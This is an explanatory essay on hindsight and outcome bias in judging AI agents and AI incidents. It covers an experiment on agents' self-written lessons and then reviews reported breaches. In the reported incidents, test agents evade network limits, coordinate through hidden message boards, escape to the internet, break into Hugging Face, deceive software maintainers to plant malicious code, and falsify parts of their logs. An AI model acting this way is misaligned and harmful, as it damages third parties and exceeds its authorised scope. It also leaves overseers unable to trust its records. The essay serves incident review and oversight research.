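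In a sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (about 84%) and the worse one in 145 of 240 (about 60%). One more failure would change the better tool's record to 202 of 241, still about 84%. Nakayashiki designed every task so that the better tool would remain better after any single further result.

The experiment had three steps:

1. A scripted agent used one of the tools, and the run either succeeded or failed with a temporary error. Nakayashiki assigned the result, so it revealed nothing about the quality of the choice.
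2. A model read about the run and wrote a lesson. It followed instructions from ReasoningBank, a published method for building an agent's memory, which uses one set of instructions after a success and another after a failure.
3. A fresh session of the same model read the log, the result of the previous run and one note, and named the tool it would use first in the next run. The note was the lesson, a lesson written from the opposite result, an irrelevant fact or an unexplained order to use the worse tool.

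Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers. The table shows how often they chose the worse tool when the previous run had used the better one.

| Note in memory | Previous run succeeded | Previous run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Lesson written from a success | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Lesson written from a failure | 0.2% | 11.6% |
| Order to use the worse tool | 15.0% | 17.6% |

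When the models were given the lesson that matched the previous result, a failure raised the share choosing the worse tool by 11.5 percentage points. When they were given the irrelevant fact, a failure raised it by 0.3 points. The difference is 11.2 points (95% confidence interval 9.7 to 12.6). The models had already been given the log and told about the failure, so the lesson contained no new observation of either tool. They behaved somewhat like the basketball coaches who changed their line-up after a one-point loss.

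The lesson had this effect only when the model also read that the previous run had failed. The experiment can't show whether the lesson's advice caused the switch or mentioning the failure twice was enough, because no note mentioned the failure again without giving advice.

The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the tasks where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and 18.1 points in the other half. Without that statement, there may have been good reason to suspect that the tool was still faulty, so much of the 11.2-point average may not be clear error. The models were also told only that their notes came from earlier runs, so they may have treated a lesson as drawing on more experience than the log contained.

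Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool had succeeded, models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. The corresponding difference was 0.2 points (interval −0.1 to 0.5). One possible reason is that after a failure, ReasoningBank has the model work out why the run failed and how to prevent that next time, which assumes that something needs to change. After a lucky success, the log still contains a strong reason to avoid the worse tool. The scripted agent also explained its choice of the better tool but not of the worse one, which could have contributed to the difference between failures and successes.

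### Differences between models and two remedies

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the comparisons used to measure the effect of a failure. The estimated effect was small for GPT-6 Luna (3.1 points) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (4.7 points). The other six models showed clear effects, from 10.5 points for Grok 4.7 to 35.2 points for Qwen 3.8 Max.

Two-thirds of the lessons that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote after a failure named the worse tool, but none led the model to choose it. In one, Opus called the failure "expected variance" and wrote that it did not show the choice had been wrong. None of Grok's lessons named the worse tool, yet Grok sometimes switched to it. Nakayashiki printed three lessons that led models to switch. All three sensibly recommended trying the other tool after an error during a run, but the models wrongly applied this advice to the first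 choice in a new run.

Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. One added a three-sentence note asking the model to judge the decision by what was known before the result, and to recommend something different only if the decision had been unsound. Across all 11 models, this reduced choices of the worse tool after a failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other used the same instructions after successes and failures and let the model answer that nothing needed to change. This reduced the figure to 3.1%.

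The table shows the results for the six models with clear effects.

| Model | Original lesson | Lesson with the added note | Same instructions for both results | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
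| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

The added note, which resembles a warning about outcome bias, clearly helped three of the six models. The shared instructions clearly helped five, but neither remedy clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The shared instructions made two changes at once, so either change could have caused the improvement. Both remedies might stop an agent from learning when a tool really has broken, but Nakayashiki did not test this.

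Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost never followed the unexplained order to use the worse tool, but their own lessons sometimes led them to choose it. Developers who test only whether an agent resists planted instructions could therefore miss bad choices that result from the agent's own lessons.

Nakayashiki registered the analysis in advance and published the data, but the work is a preprint by a single author who used language models for most of it, including the design and the reviews. Each model made one choice between two tools after reading one lesson, so the results don't show how often real agents make this mistake or what happens as lessons accumulate. In the sample task, an 11.2-point increase in choices of the worse tool would cause about 2.7 more failures in every 100 runs that follow a chance failure.

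### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

A user could tell a model to judge a decision as if it hadn't read the outcome. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested this kind of instruction with race and gender instead of outcomes. Christian and Mazor gave two models 65 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. Each decision had eight versions that differed in the person's race and gender, and one that mentioned neither.

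The table shows how far the models' answers were, on average, from their answers to the version without race and gender. The distance is the difference in the logarithm of the odds of answering "yes", so a distance of 1.34 means the odds differed by a factor of about 4.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
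| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a version with them removed, after reading the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from those the models gave when they lacked the information, although some systematic differences between groups became smaller. The worst result came from asking the model what it would have decided if it hadn't known, which is essentially what researchers ask people in the hypothetical design.

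*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used a similar instruction with outcomes. Models estimated how likely an event was in each of 90 short everyday situations. In separate sessions, they were told that the event had happened, then asked to ignore the outcome and estimate the event's likelihood from the situation alone. If the instruction had not removed hindsight bias, these estimates should have been higher than those made without the outcome.

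Jhang found no such increase in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Jhang tested in two settings. The models' estimates were slightly lower on average, perhaps because the models corrected too far. Without the instruction to set the outcome aside, estimates for the same prediction were 3.9 points higher for Sonnet and 0.9 points higher for Gemini in its higher setting. The instruction therefore affected the answers but didn't exactly restore the earlier ones. The situations came from a public dataset, so the models may have seen them in training.

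These results are compatible with those of Almeida and colleagues, who used older models and a story in which somebody might be to blame, and who didn't tell the models to ignore the outcome. Both experiments provide only indirect evidence about outcome bias in models that rate decisions, because the models, unlike the people in Baron and Hershey's study, did not rate the quality of a decision after learning the exact risk.

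### Asking for several estimates

Averaging several estimates from one person can be more accurate than using just one, so Jhang also asked models for five weighted estimates. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol's single estimate was a 2% chance that a keen birdwatcher was a long-haul truck driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The five estimates are not independent, because a model writes them all in one response.

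Asking for five estimates did not consistently reduce errors. In one test, models read that an event had happened and then estimated its probability, so the right answer was 100%. This test measures whether a model accepts a reported fact, not whether it can ignore one. The method increased the average error of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, by 10.7 points and reduced Sonnet's by 4.2 points.

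When models had to set the outcome aside, Sonnet and Gemini in its higher setting gave higher estimates, relative to their original predictions, when asked for five estimates instead of one. The difference was about 4.5 points for Gemini. Their single estimates had been too low, so the increase could have brought them closer to the original predictions or pushed them too high.

### Asking a copy that does not know

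Christian and Mazor's alternative is self-blinding, in which a model sends the case to a fresh copy of itself without the biasing information, so that information can't affect the copy's answer. A person who has learned the outcome has no such copy to consult, so a hospital needs a different reviewer for an outcome-blind review.

Models don't always use the copy, and they sometimes fail to hide the information from it. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the copy in only 24% of cases, and a third of its requests revealed the person's gender through pronouns. It used the copy in 35% of cases when asked what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender. Christian and Mazor therefore also supplied answers from copies that had read correctly edited cases. The models usually accepted these answers but sometimes overruled them. A developer would be safer removing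 the information and using the copy's answer directly.

A developer could apply the same method to outcomes by giving one copy of the model the case up to the moment of decision and another copy the full case. Comparing many answers from each would show how much the outcome affected the model's judgment of that case. Researchers studying people usually have to compare groups, because someone who judges a case twice may remember their first answer.

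The difference would not by itself prove bias, because the outcome might reveal something relevant about the decision. Even with the outcome removed from the case, a fresh copy of the model may have learned in training how a famous trial or accident ended. Jhang cites research showing that models have trouble simulating ignorance of events they have learned about.

A model can also record its view before it learns something that might bias it. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) had agents write down their main claims, the checks they had made and their confidence before reading a user's criticism. In one test of code reviews, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite abandoned correct work after mistaken criticism 28.4% of the time without this record, but never with it. Writing the same record after reading the criticism helped very little. Bui works at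 Google and tested only Google's models, and the study examined responses to criticism, not to outcomes. Still, the result supports writing down a forecast before the event instead of trying to reconstruct it later.

Agents that learn from their own runs still need to see outcomes so they can notice when a tool has stopped working. One copy of the agent could judge the choice of tool without seeing the latest result, and another could add that result to the log and check whether the tool's overall record had changed. In Nakayashiki's sample task, the first copy would approve the better tool, and the second would find that that tool's success rate was still about 84%.

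## How should an AI incident be judged once the damage is known?

Incident investigators usually start from the damage and work backwards. *Behind Human Error* (2010), by the accident researchers David Woods, Sidney Dekker and their colleagues, argues that reviewers who know how an accident ended simplify the situation people faced. An ambiguous alarm looks like a clear warning, and reviewers overlook the other alarms that came to nothing and the other work staff had to do. To avoid this, a reviewer can first reconstruct what each person saw, in order, and what they were trying to achieve.

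Many software companies hold blameless reviews. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) tells reviewers to assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. This helps reviewers collect facts, because people are more likely to report their own mistakes if they don't expect to be punished for them. But the assumption is a poor basis for judging a decision, because it rules out in advance that the decision was bad.

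### When luck prevents the damage

A near miss is an event in which dangerous conduct, by chance, causes little or no harm. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to rate a fictional manager who was short of time and skipped investigating a possible design fault in an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, the fault caused a problem, but the position of the sun happened to save the spacecraft. In a third, the same problem ended the mission. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the smooth mission, and lower after the failure. Yet the near miss and the failure revealed the same fault, so they were equally good evidence about the manager's decision.

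Near misses can also encourage people to take risks. In another experiment by the same researchers, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely sandstorm that had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. About three-quarters of those who knew that the rover had survived earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others. Earlier survival is only weak evidence against the 40% figure, because a rover facing that risk would still survive three storms in a row about 22% of the time (0.6³).

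### What did OpenAI know before the breach?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI published a technical report on the breach in August. The table separates what happened from what OpenAI's staff knew at the time.

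| Date | What happened | What OpenAI staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| From 8 May | Agents in training tried to get around network limits and began leaving messages for one another | Around 26 May, one team saw some of the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents in a hacking test gained administrator access to a shared software service | Responders found signs of this on 5 July |
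| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Responders traced it to the test and saw that agents were exchanging messages, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The service crashed | Responders discovered the takeover, shut the service down and began blocking the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | Nobody knew about another flaw in the service |
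| 8–13 July | Agents used that flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI connected its agents with the breach on 20 July |

Anyone who reads the table from top to bottom sees a series of warnings leading to a breach, the kind of simplification Woods and Dekker describe. The responders on 27 June saw only one alert. To judge the advice not to stop the test, a reviewer needs to know how many similar alerts staff had handled and how many had proved harmless. But one criticism doesn't depend on hindsight, because the responders had already worked out that agents in a hacking test were communicating through a service meant only for installing software.

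A reviewer can also set the breach aside when assessing the decision to resume testing on 7 July. Staff knew that agents had taken over a shared service. They had blocked the routes they knew about and had to estimate how likely the agents were to find another. Suppose an escape would do 50 times as much harm as delaying the tests for a week of further checks. The delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an escape by more than 2 percentage points. Specialists who have seen only the record up to 7 July are best placed to judge whether the checks would have reduced the risk by that much.

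The judgment also depends on whose knowledge the reviewer considers. OpenAI says the message board and its significance were not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response, although responders had identified it on 27 June. The leaders may have decided reasonably given the information that reached them, while the company failed to pass on what its staff had found.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI said more mildly that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The timeline partly supports both verdicts. To tell whether hindsight bias influenced either one, we would need comparable judgments from people who hadn't heard about the breach.

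OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. A fairer test would use incidents that the system's designers had not studied, and would count false alarms.

### Judging a case with no known damage

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later that month. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran hacking exercises 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers, one of whom refused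 the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI nevertheless judged the incident mainly by the agents' conduct. It ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert and assessed each action for the harm it could have caused. It called the incident serious and pointed out that in several cases only human vigilance had kept the agents from succeeding. Others also paid attention to the conduct. The AI Incident Database, a public register, lists the case as *Incident 1633* (2026) while noting that no harm was identified, and Scientific American stressed the deception in the headline of *AI agents went rogue again*. The maintainer's refusal is not evidence of restraint by the agent, which kept trying after people had challenged the code.

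The breach of Hugging Face had become public a few days earlier, which may have made AISI quicker to recognise the danger. That would be reasonable, since the breach was evidence of what such agents could do.

OpenAI's own near misses had less effect on its testing. Agents reached the internet in May and took over a service in June, and hacking tests were running again by 7 July. The lack of serious damage may have reassured staff, as it reassured participants in the rover experiment, but the sequence of events doesn't show this, because staff may have believed their repairs were sufficient.

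An organisation that wants to learn from near misses has to look for them, because there is no damage for anyone to complain about. By early August, AISI had scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Could anyone have foreseen it?

A claim that nobody could have foreseen an incident needs as much checking as a claim that it was obvious. OpenAI describes the breach as an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But staff had already seen agents messaging each other in May, and OpenAI values persistence in its models. OpenAI could also have estimated how many tasks were impossible, since no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 in the test.

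These factors were also connected. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among the 198 unsolved ones, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. If impossible tasks lead agents to look for help, the factors are more likely to occur together than if they were independent.

There had also been public warnings. The *June 2026 progress report* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, catalogued incidents by how far agents had knowingly exceeded their limits. Its examples of this included breaking out of test environments and using exploits to reach the internet.

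The scale of the breach was harder to predict. METR later investigated it with a researcher from Redwood Research, and the resulting *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. One of the investigators wrote *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* for Planned Obsolescence. Hindsight usually makes events seem less surprising, so an admission of surprise afterwards is fairly credible. But someone outside OpenAI would have known less than its staff about what happened in May and June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* expresses the opposite view in its title. A forecast dated before July would be better evidence of what people expected than either title.

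Whether the breach was foreseeable depends on how precisely we describe it. By 7 July, OpenAI had good reason to think agents might escape their test environment again. It had much less reason to expect hundreds of them to cooperate in breaking into a particular company. But stronger isolation would have helped against either, so staff didn't have to predict the details to see a need for it.

AISI says it had not anticipated the extent and severity of its agents' behaviour, but it accepts that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Evidence available before the incident supports that criticism. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had already reported a significant improvement in simulated attacks by an earlier model from Anthropic, which also developed the model behind most of the unsanctioned actions. OpenAI had also disclosed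 the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, four days before the first of those actions.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) went further, calling the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled safety filters. He wrote this after the result was known, but both facts had been available to AISI before the test. The number of runs also matters, because an event that is unlikely in one run can be likely over a whole experiment. If someone had put the chance of an unsanctioned action at only 1% per run, the chance of at least one in 122 independent runs would have been 1 − 0.99¹²² ≈ 71%. This calculation doesn't show that anyone should have expected an attempt to deceive real people.

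### What can logs and recorded reasoning show?

After a human accident, investigators have to ask people what they were thinking, and hindsight may distort their answers. Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can store it with a log of the systems' actions. METR examined about 1,300 such transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. The agents' instructions allowed only one intended way of completing each task, and their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope. Over 90% of the agents already active on the board joined in. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in the comments on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. This evidence about the agents' conduct would be just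 as relevant if the attack had failed.

The record is less clear in AISI's case. OpenAI writes in a separate account of the tests that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. The instructions did not explain how agents could use the open internet. AISI could not establish when the main agent understood that its actions affected the real world. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that in another incident, involving Anthropic's tests, a model had been told it had no internet access and treated real systems as part of the exercise. Similar actions can therefore be a deliberate breach of a limit in one case and partly a mistake about the facts in another.

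Logs can also be wrong. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The changes it found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements may refer to different records, but if they refer to the same ones, at least one is wrong.

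Even an accurate log needs interpretation. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. METR's investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. They warned that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing and may have made the agents' conduct look better than it was. A model's written reasoning may also have little influence on what it does, as Yu and colleagues found for some tasks. OpenAI recognises in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that auditors need methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

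METR's investigation covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's safeguards or response, so it did not independently establish whether staff should have acted earlier. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information, although METR said nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. A LessWrong reader called for the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have.

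### Running the situation again

Nobody can repeat an operation on a patient who has died, but a developer can sometimes put an AI system back in the same situation many times. This helps to separate the system's conduct from its luck:

probability of harm = probability of dangerous conduct × probability that such conduct causes harm

OpenAI built a test from the Hugging Face incident to measure how often a model goes beyond its authorised targets when its task is difficult or impossible. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without the safeguards used in products, while the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 0.0%. These figures estimate only the first probability in the formula. If going beyond the targets caused harm 2% of the time (an invented figure), Sol would cause harm in about 1% of runs, and most reviewers who looked at a single run would see nothing wrong.

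A test that finds no dangerous conduct should also be read with caution. If a model behaves well in 100 test runs, its true rate of dangerous conduct could still be as high as 3%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and at a rate of 0.1%, 20 out of 20,000 agents would act dangerously. A model may also behave differently in another situation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra attacked software maintainers and created fake identities in independent simulated tests.

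AISI's exercise provides similar evidence because it repeated its tasks. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. Those using GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, or 3%. These estimates are rough because some later agents found and used material that earlier ones had left behind. We can learn even less from the lack of known harm. If the ten runs with unsanctioned actions had been independent, finding no harm would be compatible with a 26% chance of harm in each. The final result also depended on particular people, such as the maintainer, and a simulation can only imitate them.

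A rerun should use the settings that fit the question. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that agents became over 100 times less likely to attack out-of-scope systems when it added the instructions and software it uses in its products. That result helps estimate the risk to customers, but someone judging the July tests needs the settings used in July. The main model may also be unavailable, since OpenAI restricted access to it after the breach and METR could not query it. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the most direct rerun. OpenAI could let investigators test a copy in a better isolated environment.

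### A review in three parts

A single verdict that an incident was "serious" or "unforeseeable" mixes several judgments. A review can instead answer three questions separately.

| Question | Main evidence | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct: did each person and system act well, given their instructions and information? | Instructions, logs and decisions from before the damage | Correct the system or change how staff work |
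| Foreseeability: how likely did harm seem beforehand, and to whom? | Dated warnings, test results and forecasts, including warnings that came to nothing | Decide who should have taken more care and strengthen safeguards |
| Harm: what damage occurred, and how much was likely? | Losses, repairs and reruns | Compensate victims and set priorities |

Reviewers who don't know the outcome should answer the first two questions where possible. The same questions apply to harmless incidents. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code and it had caused damage, only the answer about harm would have changed.

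Each party's conduct needs to be judged separately. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that people set rules and limits before an agent acts and inspect its work afterwards. They distinguish failures in specifying the rules, translating them for the system, complying with them and inspecting what happened. AISI failed to explain how agents could use the internet, which was a failure of specification. The agents that knowingly attacked Hugging Face failed to comply. If staff misjudged the alert on 27 June, that was a failure of inspection.

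Baum and colleagues also argue that whoever deploys an agent must answer for what it does, even if they are not at fault, because they had a chance to take precautions beforehand. On this view, OpenAI would owe Hugging Face an explanation even if a review found that all its staff had made reasonable decisions.

Organisations can make later reviews easier by setting standards before anything goes wrong. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish, within 30 minutes of being called, that a severe alert is a false alarm. The rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but a reviewer can check whether staff followed it without being told whether any damage occurred.
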